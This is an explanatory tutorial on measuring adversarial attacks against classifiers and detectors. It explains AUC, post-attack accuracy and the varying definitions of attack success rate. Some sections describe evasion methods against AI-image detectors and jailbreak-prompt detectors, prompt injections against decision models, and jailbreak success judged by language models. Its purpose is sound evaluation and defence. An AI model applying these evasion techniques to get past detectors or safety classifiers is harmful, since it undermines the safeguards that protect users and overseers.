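# Measuring adversarial attacks on classifiers: attack success rate, accuracy and AUC after attack

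## Scores, thresholds and attacks

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, get it wrong. Many of the classifiers that people have reason to attack are detectors, which have only two classes. They look for AI-generated images, chatbot-written text, or prompts that try to get a language model to break its safety rules. Researchers test a detector by attacking it and measuring how much worse it performs. They mainly report accuracy after the attack (the share of test inputs the detector still gets right), attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal), or AUC (the area under a curve that describes how well the detector separates the two classes).

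AUC, accuracy and attack success rate may therefore give different impressions of the same attack. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, attacked a detector of AI-generated images by altering a strip along the bottom of each generated image, roughly where a meme caption would go. AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.938, and accuracy fell from 0.992 to 0.820. The share of generated images that the detector passed as real, which is one form of attack success rate, rose from 0.010 to 0.356. The AUC after the attack still looks excellent, although the detector missed more than a third of the generated images. The measures can even move in opposite directions. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *AdAUC*, give a small example in which an attack cuts accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 while AUC rises from 0.714 to 0.762.

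Neither case involves a mistake in the arithmetic. The three numbers depend on different steps between an input and a verdict.

### From score to decision

A detector first gives each input a score. A higher score means that the input more likely belongs to the positive class, the one the detector exists to flag: generated images, say, or malicious prompts. The other class is negative, or benign. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, a benchmark of attacked images for testing detectors, write the rule this way:

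flag x if f(x) ≥ τ

Here f(x) is the score of image x, between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. This scale is a convention, and other classifiers produce scores that can be negative and put the threshold at zero. A score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean that 70% of inputs with that score are positive.

In this example, a detector scores ten inputs and uses a threshold of 0.5. The five negatives score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and the five positives score 0.35, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The detector flags four of the positives (true positives) and misses the one at 0.35 (a false negative). It flags none of the negatives, so it has five true negatives and no false positives (false alarms). Its clean accuracy, its accuracy before any attack, is (4 + 5)/10 = 9/10.

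Accuracy pools the two classes, so it can hide how often a detector misses positives. If the same detector faced 95 negatives and five positives, passed all the negatives and still missed one positive, its accuracy would be 99/100, although it would be no better at catching positives. Two rates measure the classes separately. The true positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of positives that the detector flags, which is 4/5 = 0.8 for the ten inputs. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, which is 0/5 = 0. Each threshold produces one pair of these rates, called an operating point.

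### The ROC curve and the area under it

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so both rates rise or stay put as it comes down. For the ten scores it goes like this:

| Threshold | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.40 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
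| 0.35 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For the ten scores, the curve goes straight up to a TPR of 0.8, right to an FPR of 0.2, up to a TPR of 1.0, and then right to the corner where both rates are 1.0. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers) is 0.2 × 0.8 for the first strip plus 0.8 × 1.0 for the rest, which makes 0.96.

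The area has a more useful reading. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists that it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. To compute it, compare every positive with every negative. Each pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher score, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the negative has the higher score, and the AUC is the average:

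AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

The five positives and five negatives form 5 × 5 = 25 positive-negative pairs. The positives at 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 each score higher than all five negatives, which gives 20 correctly ordered pairs. The positive at 0.35 scores higher than the negatives at 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 but lower than the one at 0.40, which gives four more. So the AUC is 24/25 = 0.96, the same as the area. The two calculations agree because each pair corresponds to one 0.2 by 0.2 square of the plot, and only the square for 0.35 and 0.40 lies above the curve.

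The rule for ties matters when a detector gives only a few distinct scores, and has little effect when scores are finely graded. In Hanley and McNeil's example, a reader rated brain scans of 109 patients on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans form 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the same rating in 310, so the AUC is (2,487 + 155)/2,958 = 0.893. Counting ties as failures would have given 0.841.

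The AUC depends only on the order of the scores because the calculation uses only comparisons between them. Squaring each of the ten scores preserves their order, so the AUC stays at 0.96. But 0.70 becomes 0.49, so the detector now misses two positives at the threshold of 0.5, and accuracy drops to 8/10. An AUC of 1 means that every positive outranks every negative, 0.5 is what random scores would give, and 0 means that every negative outranks every positive. The AUC does not measure whether the threshold is well chosen.

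### Attacks as optimisation

These measures apply to attacks made after training, when the classifier is already in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls them evasion attacks and distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, in which the attacker tampers with training. In an evasion attack, the attacker can change only the input.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared at a conference in 2013, turned this into an optimisation problem. Starting from a malicious input x₀, the attacker looks for an input x that solves

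minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ D

where g is the classifier's score, d measures how far x has moved from x₀, and D is the largest change allowed. Their method is gradient descent. It moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the score, pulls it back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step goes too far, and stops when another step would gain almost nothing. The search can get stuck at a point where the score is still above the threshold, so a failed search does not prove that no evading input exists.

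The limit D is part of the attack budget, which covers how far the input may change and how many queries or attempts the attacker gets. The measure of distance depends on the type of input. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest capping the number of words the spammer can alter, since too many changes would destroy the message's meaning. For malicious PDF files, they treat removing content as infeasible, so the attacker can only add it. For images, researchers usually cap the change to each pixel value at ε. Eddoubi and colleagues use caps of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 of the full brightness range and let the attack change the whole image. Budhkar and colleagues also use 16/255, but only inside a band that covers 22% of the image's height. The budgets therefore differ considerably even when ε is 16/255 in both papers, which makes the results hard to compare directly.

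Real attackers may not use optimisation at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing web page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

### How far to push

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides evasion attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks maximise the classifier's error within a given limit ε, and their results are reported as a success rate at that ε. Minimum-norm attacks find the smallest change that produces an error, and their results are often reported as a median distance. Minimum-norm results also give the success rate for every ε at once, because the success rate at ε is the share of inputs whose smallest successful change is at most ε.

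The choice also determines where the attacked scores end up. A minimum-norm attack is typically boundary-stopping, so it halts as soon as the input crosses the threshold. Biggio and colleagues preferred a score-minimising attack, which pushes a positive's score as low as the budget allows, because a defender can undo a boundary-stopping attack by moving the threshold slightly. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, a positive is misclassified whether the attack leaves its score at 0.49 or 0.01. The difference between those scores matters if the defender can move the threshold or if the evaluation uses AUC.

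*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) notes that inputs which one classifier gets wrong with high confidence are more likely to fool a different classifier too, but they require larger changes.

Most of this assumes a one-sided attack, where the attacker starts from a positive and wants the detector to miss it. An attacker may also want a false alarm, for instance to get a genuine video dismissed as a fake. *CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated political video, separately reports the TPR when the attacker disguises generated clips ("evasion") and the false-alarm rate when the attacker makes real clips look generated ("framing"). A two-sided attack, which targets both classes together, can damage the ranking far more than a one-sided attack with the same ε, because it lowers the scores of positives and raises those of negatives.

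### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target, including its parameters, and can compute exactly which changes lower the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the target's internals. Some black-box attackers send queries and learn from the scores or decisions the target returns. Others use a transfer attack, in which they build the adversarial input on a different model that they have white-box access to and try it on the target. NIST also asks anyone proposing a defence to test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence.

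The difference is large in practice. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested two attacks on 60 detector configurations. The attacks had mean success rates of 99.78% and 99.96% on the detectors they were optimised against (the white-box setting), but could still transfer poorly to other detectors. Weak attacks cannot explain the poor transfer, given how high the white-box rates were.

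Eddoubi and colleagues show how much a detector's AUC after attack can depend on which models the attack was built on. One of their convolutional detectors has an AUC of 0.99 on clean images and 0.00, a completely reversed ranking, under a two-sided white-box attack with an ε of 16/255. When they built the same kind of attack on any one of three detectors that use CLIP, a pretrained vision model with a different architecture, the AUC was 0.93, which would make the detector look robust if reported alone. When they built it on the six other detectors in their pool together, the AUC fell to 0.13.

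### Decisions, changes of decision, and ranking

Accuracy after an attack depends on the decisions the detector then makes across the whole test set at one threshold. Attack success rate usually measures how often the attacker changed a decision. The detector misses the positive at 0.35 even before the attack, so that input lowers accuracy, but the attacker has no correct decision there to overturn. Papers differ on whether to count such inputs as successes.

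AUC depends on how a classifier ranks inputs, not on its decisions. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies detectors that spot jailbreak prompts from a language model's internal activity. It treats a change in AUC as a change in how attacks rank against benign prompts, and a change in TPR as a change in how many attacks the detector catches at its chosen operating point.

This explains the odd-looking result from Budhkar and colleagues. After the attack, their detector caught 64.4% of the generated images and missed 35.6%. If every image it caught outranked every real photograph, those images would contribute 0.644 to the AUC, and the missed ones would have to contribute the remaining 0.294. That requires a missed image to outrank a random photograph about 83% of the time (0.294/0.356). So the attack pushed more than a third of the generated images below the threshold, but most of them still scored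 higher than most photographs. A lower threshold might have caught many of them, with some additional false alarms.

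## Accuracy after an attack

Post-attack accuracy, also called robust or adversarial accuracy, is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attacker has changed them. Ideally, an input would count as correct only if no change within the attack budget could make the classifier get it wrong. In practice, researchers count an input as correct if the attacks they ran found no such change.

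Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the ideal quantity through the smallest change that causes an error on each input:

accuracy(ε) = (inputs whose smallest error-causing change is larger than ε) / (all inputs)

If the classifier gets an input wrong before any attack, its smallest error-causing change is zero, so it counts as an error at every budget. The formula therefore gives the clean accuracy at ε = 0. Scionis and colleagues calculate measured accuracy by using the smallest error-causing change that their attacks found. Because an attack may miss the true smallest change and find only a larger one, measured accuracy can be higher than the ideal accuracy on the same inputs but never lower.

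At a threshold of 0.5, the detector got nine of the ten inputs from the previous section right. Suppose the budget lets an attacker lower any positive's score by up to 0.25. The positive at 0.70 could then drop to 0.45, while those at 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 would stay above the threshold, so the ideal post-attack accuracy is 8/10. If a weaker attack lowers scores by only 0.15, the positive at 0.70 drops only to 0.55 and the measured accuracy is still 9/10. The attack is one-sided, so the five negatives keep their original scores and count as correct in both figures.

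Researchers use the measured version because they usually cannot compute the ideal one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average behaviour, but not worst-case behaviour. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

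### Combining attacks input by input

Different attacks often succeed on different inputs. Suppose a classifier gets all ten test inputs right, attack A breaks inputs 1 to 4, and attack B breaks inputs 4 to 6. Accuracy is 60% under A and 70% under B, so the average is 65%. But only inputs 7 to 10 survive both attacks, so the combined accuracy is 40%. Combined accuracy is never higher than accuracy under the strongest single attack, which is never higher than the average. Averaging therefore overstates robustness unless all the attacks break exactly the same inputs.

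Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran four attacks, together known as AutoAttack, on 49 image classifiers from papers that proposed defences. They counted an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeded. One classifier had a clean accuracy of 92.82% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Individually, the attacks reduced its accuracy to 69.62%, 66.77%, 29.73% and 29.10%, an average of 48.8%. Its accuracy against all four combined was 26.93%, about two points lower than against the strongest attack alone, because the other attacks broke some images that the strongest one missed.

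The gap between the combined figure and the strongest attack is often smaller than this. It was 0.01 points for another classifier in the same table, and Carlini and colleagues also say that the two are often very close. But nobody knows beforehand which attack will be strongest. The attack that cut the first classifier's accuracy to 29.10% left a different defence at its clean accuracy of 79.28%. The strongest attack on that defence, which cut its accuracy to 20.44%, was a black-box attack that had been one of the two weak ones against the first classifier.

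A failed attack raises the average accuracy across attacks but doesn't affect a combined figure. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), Silva, Maia and colleagues tested a network intrusion detector with a clean accuracy of 99.3%. Its accuracy after four attacks was 11.3%, 57.3%, 90.1% and 99.3%, and the last attack changed no predictions. The average is 64.5%, and adding more attacks that fail would raise it. The researchers also compute a robustness score out of 100, which combines lost accuracy with two measures of changed predictions. The detector scores 65 ("robust") when they average over attacks and 13 ("not robust") when they take the most effective attack for each goal. The lower score still uses one whole attack per goal, so combining attacks input by input could lower it further.

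The combined figure applies to an attacker who tries one attack after another until something works. That is realistic if the attacker can check the result, as in a white-box attack. The average corresponds to an attacker who picks one attack at random and gives up if it fails, which may be closer to the case where the attacker gets one attempt and no feedback. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark of defences against many kinds of attack, has separate scores for the average and the worst case.

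Combining attacks makes sense only if the attacker could use all of them. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini and colleagues (2019) assume an attacker who may choose between three budgets, which cap the change to each pixel value, the Euclidean length of the change, or the sum of the absolute pixel changes. They compared several ways to train a classifier against all three. One method trains on the output of all three attacks, and another builds a single attack that follows the most damaging of the three at every step. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifiers have average accuracies over the three budgets of 53.8% and 55.1%, a gap of 1.3 points. When the attacker may choose the budget for each image, their accuracies fall to 40.6% and 47.0%, and the gap grows to 6.4 points.

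### Accuracy against budget

Accuracy after an attack applies to a single perturbation budget, ε. Plotting it against ε gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε increases. Minimum-norm attacks produce the whole curve in one run. For fixed-budget attacks, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, use binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack works on each input.

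A single point on the curve does not show how fast accuracy is falling there or which model would be ahead at a different budget. The following accuracies for two models are invented:

| Budget ε | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 84% | 52% | 20% | 4% |
| Model B | 78% | 70% | 58% | 34% | 10% |

A paper with results only at 4/255 would show model A ahead by 14 points, and one with results only at 8/255 would show model B ahead by six. Both results would be correct for the limit tested. Model A is the better choice if attackers must keep their changes very small, for example because a person will look at the image, and model B is better if the changes can be visible.

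The area under the curve (a different area from the AUC, which comes from the ROC curve) does not distinguish the two models, because both curves have an average height of 51.5% when the points are joined by straight lines. The area also depends on clean accuracy, and Cinà and colleagues warn that this makes it unfair to compare models whose clean accuracy differs.

Scionis and colleagues show that the curves of real defences also cross, using two CIFAR-10 defences under a limit on Euclidean length. At the standard budget of 0.5, one has 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and the other 58.9%, but at larger budgets the order flips. They also score each defence by the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area for a hypothetical model that resists attacks on each image as well as the best defence in the pool does on that image. The two defences score 59.5 and 60.4, so the one that trails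 by 12 points at the standard budget scores slightly higher overall. Over the full range of budgets they tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five ranks. This is good reason to distrust a ranking based on one ε, although someone who knows what real attackers can do may still care mainly about one part of the curve.

The curve can also reveal a broken attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending it until accuracy reaches zero, since an attacker with no limit could replace the input with one from another class. If the curve levels off above zero, or rises anywhere, the attack is probably not working properly. This check must be adjusted for detectors under a one-sided attack, because the unmodified negatives keep accuracy above zero however strong the attack is.

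### When positives are rare

The share of positives in the test set determines how high that floor is. If p is that share, then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

When positives are rare, an attacker can defeat a detector completely and barely lower its accuracy. Suppose 10,000 prompts reach a chatbot and 100 of them are malicious, so p = 0.01. A detector with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.01 misses five malicious prompts and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 benign ones. It makes 104 errors, so its accuracy is 98.96%. If attackers then disguise their prompts so well that TPR falls to 0, the detector misses all 100 and still flags the 99 benign ones. It now makes 199 errors, so its accuracy is 98.01%. A detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99% in both cases.

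If FPR stays the same, the loss of accuracy is p times the loss of TPR. In a test set with equal classes, the same fall in TPR from 0.95 to 0 would reduce accuracy from 97% to 49.5%. This is the lowest accuracy such an attack can cause, so an accuracy of about 50% after a one-sided attack on a balanced test set may mean that the detector no longer detects anything. The meme-caption attack by Budhkar and colleagues lowered their detector's TPR by 34.6 points and its accuracy by 17.2 points, which is consistent with a test set with about as many generated images as real ones. If only 1% of the images had been generated, the same attack would have lowered accuracy by about a third of a point.

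At low p, accuracy depends mostly on the false alarm rate. With p = 0.01, an attack that raises FPR from 0.01 to 0.11 lowers accuracy by 9.9 points, about ten times as much as a complete loss of detection would.

The intrusion detector that Silva and colleagues attacked shows the same effect in a milder form. It sorts network traffic into one benign class and three attack classes. Under the attack that left its accuracy at 90.1%, it kept its original prediction for 906 of 1,000 samples. It kept between 88% and 95% of its predictions in each of the three larger classes, but only 34 of 49 (69%) in the smallest, where ten of the other 15 samples were now classified as benign. With only 49 samples, the smallest class has little effect on the total.

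Balanced accuracy removes the effect of class sizes by averaging the accuracy within each class. For a detector it is

balanced accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

In the chatbot example, balanced accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.495, which makes the failure obvious. But balanced accuracy treats a lost point of TPR and an extra point of FPR as equally bad, even when one does more harm than the other. A detector with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.02 has the same balanced accuracy, 0.79, as one with a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.40, though few people would regard the two as interchangeable. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many false alarms to expect when positives are rare. Before the attack, the chatbot's detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, yet 99 of its 194 flags were wrong.

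Reporting TPR and FPR separately, before and after the attack, is better because readers can then apply their own value of p and their own weights for the two kinds of error. The two rates still describe only one threshold, and TPR can be noisy when the test set has few positives. With 49 positives, a single input changes it by about two percentage points. TPR is also an average over all the positives, so a detector could miss every prompt of one kind and still have a high TPR.

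### The easiest inputs to attack

The same problem exists inside any class. Suppose a classifier keeps 90% accuracy at ε = 4/255. The 10% it gets wrong might all have needed changes close to 4/255, or changes too small to measure might have been enough. The accuracy-budget curve at small ε distinguishes these cases for inputs in the test set. It cannot show whether inputs outside the test set are easier to attack, and a real attacker can search for those.

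Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a classifier is in its errors. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) studied classifiers that may decline to answer when they are unsure. Several training methods raised post-attack accuracy but made uncertainty a worse predictor of which answers were wrong. A system that sends uncertain cases to a person could then miss more errors made with high confidence.

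Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, proposed a way to search deliberately for weak spots using canaries, which are training examples that an auditor plants to examine later how the model handles them. The idea comes from privacy audits, where researchers shifted their focus from average success rates to the records most at risk.

The auditor starts by training a reference model on the original data. For each training image x, let m(x) be the reference model's score for the true class minus its score for the runner-up. The auditor estimates how small this lead could become within the budget:

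estimated lead = m(x) − ε × ‖∇m(x)‖₁

The second term adds up how strongly the lead responds to each pixel. It is the most that a change of ε per pixel could reduce the lead if the response were linear. In the main experiment, the canaries are the 500 CIFAR-10 training images with the smallest estimated lead, 1% of the training set. The auditor replaces only the label of each image with the runner-up class, so a picture of a cat might be labeled "dog". The auditor then trains the defended model on the altered data and checks which canaries the model has learned to give the false label. For each of those, the auditor searches for a change of at most 8/255 that makes the model return the true label. Jung and Szyller report the recovery rate, which is the share of learned canaries for which this search succeeds.

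The table reports tests of three versions of adversarial training, a defence in which the model trains on attacked images. It also gives the attack success rate on ordinary test images that the model originally got right. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

| Defence | Post-attack accuracy | Attack success, ordinary images | Canaries learned | Recovered, of those learned | Recovered, of all canaries |
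|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

The canaries hardly affect the usual measure. Without them, the Madry model's post-attack accuracy was 49.43%. Yet the recovery rates are far higher than the ordinary success rates, and they differ by up to 27 points between defences whose post-attack accuracies are within three points of each other. Many recoveries also need only small changes. For the Madry model, 61% of the learned canaries recovered with changes of at most 4/255. Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defences, which guarantee that the prediction cannot change within some radius of each input, and no recovery broke a guarantee. Under one defence, the average radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images.

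The 91% and 37% figures count different events, so the gap between them is less alarming than it looks. An ordinary attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, while a recovery turns a wrong answer that the auditor planted back into the right one, which few attackers would want to do. As a control, Jung and Szyller matched each canary with an unaltered training image of the same class and a similar estimated lead. The Madry model gave the runner-up label to 23.8% of these images, and 99.16% of those recovered, with smaller changes on average than the canaries needed. The false labels therefore did not create the weakness, but they gave the auditor more cases to test by making the model start from the wrong answer more often.

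The ranking of the defences is also unreliable. The recovery rate counts only the canaries that a model learned, and the models learned very different shares of the 500 canaries. Madry has the highest recovery rate of the three, but the lowest when the rate is calculated over all 500. In a separate experiment with Madry training, showing the model ten copies of each canary instead of one raised the share it learned from 25.0% to 60.2% but cut the recovery rate from 65.6% to 35.9%. The rate therefore depends on how firmly the model has memorised the false labels as well as on how robust it is.

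Jung and Szyller say that the audit's results do not describe an average input. They tested image classifiers with ten or more classes, so its value for two-class detectors is still unknown. The recovery attack on 500 canaries took about 36 seconds, but the audit also requires training the model and usually a reference model. With Madry training, each run takes about 80 minutes on one GPU. An outside tester who has only the finished detector cannot run the audit.

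## Attack success rate

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attack's goal and which inputs count, and researchers differ on both. They also use several names for it. In *SAIPAS*, a study of attacks on software that recognises vehicles in radar images, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) cite papers that call the same quantity error rate, fooling rate and attack success rate. Some researchers also use "attack success rate" for a relative fall in AUC.

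### Goals and denominators

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 pictures into ten classes and gets 60 right. An attacker alters all 100 and wants the classifier to call them trucks, although none of them shows a truck. The classifier now gets 30 of the 60 wrong and calls 12 of those 30 trucks. Of the 40 pictures it got wrong from the start, 30 keep their wrong label, six get a different wrong label and four happen to get the right one. None of the 40 ends up as a truck. The ASR depends on the definition:

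| What counts as a success | Out of | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong after the attack | all inputs | 66/100 | 66% |
| Right before, wrong after | inputs first classified correctly | 30/60 | 50% |
| Any change of prediction | all inputs | 40/100 | 40% |
| Right before, in the attacker's chosen class after | inputs first classified correctly | 12/60 | 20% |

Cinà and colleagues count all errors over the whole test set, so ASR equals one minus post-attack accuracy. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) does the same for untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer counts as a success. The drawback is that an attack that changed nothing would still have an ASR of 40% here, because the classifier already gets 40 pictures wrong.

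Errors the target made before the attack can also distort figures calculated from the ASR. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* divides the ASR of a transfer attack by the ASR of a white-box attack on the same target, to account for targets that are hard to attack even with white-box access. If the white-box attack raised the target's error rate from 40% to 80%, a transfer attack with no effect would still score 0.40/0.80 = 50%, unless the researchers had first removed the inputs the target already got wrong.

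*SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that combine several kinds of input, counts only inputs that the model got right before the attack, so that existing errors do not inflate the rate. Lemeire and colleagues use the same denominator.

*RobustBlack* (2024) counts any change of prediction as a success. Silva and colleagues call this the misclassification rate and reserve "attack success rate" for attacks that reach a chosen class. Counting changes requires no true labels, but it includes as successes the four pictures that the attack accidentally corrected.

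An attacker who needs a particular wrong answer will succeed less often than one who accepts any wrong answer. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both success rates for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a model's input. The targets were decision models, which choose from a list of options or give a score instead of writing free text. Across six models, the injections turned 22.5% to 86.3% of correct decisions wrong. The share that turned into the attacker's chosen answer was four to seven percentage points lower.

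With only two classes, this distinction disappears for inputs that the detector originally classified correctly, because there is only one wrong answer. The choice of denominator still affects the success rate. After the meme-caption attack by Budhkar and colleagues, the detector missed 35.6% of all generated images. If these include the 1% it had missed before the attack, the attack succeeded on 34.9% of the images the detector had originally caught. The two figures are close only because the detector missed so few images before the attack.

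### From success rate to accuracy

If the denominator is the inputs first classified correctly, ASR and clean accuracy together determine post-attack accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets C of N inputs right and the attack breaks S of those C. Clean accuracy is C/N and ASR is S/C. If every input that was wrong before the attack stays wrong, C − S inputs are right afterwards, so

post-attack accuracy = (C − S)/N = (C/N) × (1 − S/C) = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

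The assumption does not hold for the picture classifier. With a clean accuracy of 60% and an ASR of 50%, its post-attack accuracy should be 30%, but it is 34% because the attack corrected four of its original errors. If r is the share of original errors that the attack corrects, the full formula adds (1 − clean accuracy) × r, which here is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Researchers can avoid the extra term by still counting original errors as errors after the attack, even if the attack corrects them, as the accuracy-budget curve in the previous section does.

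The extra term matters when researchers estimate ASR from accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) had only the attacked images for some attacks, not the originals, so it estimated ASR using a similar set of clean images. A check on 36 models and 19 attacks for which both versions were available found that this method underestimated ASR, because some images that were misclassified before the attack were classified correctly after it. For the picture classifier, the relative loss of accuracy is (60 − 34)/60 = 43%, although the attack changed 50% of the correct answers to wrong ones.

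For a detector under a one-sided attack, the same formula applies only to the positives, so TPR after the attack equals TPR before the attack times (1 − ASR). Multiplying the detector's overall accuracy by (1 − ASR) would be wrong because the attacker doesn't change the negatives.

The formula also explains how ASR and accuracy can rank two classifiers in opposite orders:

| | Clean accuracy | ASR | Post-attack accuracy |
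|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 45% | 52.25% |
| Classifier B | 70% | 30% | 49% |

The attack breaks a larger share of A's correct answers, yet A still gets more inputs right because it got more right before the attack. A is therefore the better choice for use under this attack. *RobustBlack* uses ASR because post-attack accuracy depends on clean performance as well as robustness. That is reasonable for studying what an attack does, but a classifier that was rarely right even before the attack can also have a low ASR.

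A less obvious problem with conditioning on correct answers is that the two rates are measured on different inputs. A's ASR covers the 95% of inputs that A gets right, and B's covers the 70% that B gets right. If B gets only the easy inputs right, and easy inputs are also harder to attack, B's ASR will look better than it would on A's inputs. Comparing the classifiers on the inputs that both get right removes this problem but ignores how they do on the rest.

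### Repeated attempts

So far each input has had one attack and one outcome. Many attackers can try again, and the researcher must then decide how to turn several outcomes into one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 392, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 would therefore have an ASR of about 98% if researchers allowed 392 attempts and counted any success. The two rules diverge quickly even with ten attempts:

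| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | Success in all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 34.9% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90.4% |

The average chance of success per attempt is not enough to predict either result, because the chance varies between inputs. Suppose the average is 20%. If every input has a 20% chance, the attack will succeed at least once on almost all of them in 49 attempts. If the attack always succeeds on a fifth of the inputs and never on the rest, the ASR stays at 20% however many attempts the attacker makes.

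Lan and colleagues distinguish between success per input, where an input counts if at least one of its altered versions succeeds, and success per version. Before filtering, they had 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 inputs, an average of between seven and eight per input. If every input had eight versions and exactly one succeeded, the attack success rate would be 100% per input and 12.5% per version.

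Counting an attack as successful if at least one attempt succeeds suits an attacker who can retry and check the result, as it does when combining different attacks. Requiring every attempt to succeed measures how reliable an attack is, which matters if the attacker wants to use it repeatedly or pass it on.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) applied the strict rule to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules. Their study covers four attacks and five language models. Another model, called a judge, decided up to ten times whether each jailbreak had succeeded. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack's ASR dropped from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks by ASR stayed the same.

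The researchers traced the decline to randomness in the judge's output, which the temperature setting controls. When they set the temperature to zero, the ASR was the same for one evaluation and for ten. At the highest setting, the ten-verdict ASR of one attack was 32%, compared with 86% at zero.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single evaluation inflates ASR. This is plausible for borderline responses, but requiring ten harmful verdicts can also reject real successes. If the judge correctly labels a harmful response 90% of the time, that response gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. A majority vote would reduce the noise without this bias. It is also unclear how much data the figures are based on, since the paper mentions a ten-prompt evaluation set in its results and 1,000 prompts in its appendix.

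### When two success rates are comparable

Differences in counting matter most when researchers use ASR to claim that one attack is stronger or one system is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which mostly discusses jailbreaks, argues that such published comparisons often lack support.

They argue that if one attack succeeds on 65% of a set of prompts and another on 40%, calling the first attack better is a claim about prompts beyond the test. Each ASR therefore serves as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. The comparison is meaningful if these probabilities are worth comparing and each ASR is a valid measurement of its probability.

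A medical trial would violate the first condition if it compared the two-year survival rate of patients on a new drug with the three-year survival rate of patients on the old one. No sample size would make that comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same fault in a paper that reported an ASR of 0.89 for one jailbreak method and 0.31 for another. For the first method, a scoring model picked the most promising of 392 responses to each prompt, while the second method had only one response per prompt. The gap therefore combines any real difference between the methods with the effect of 391 extra attempts.

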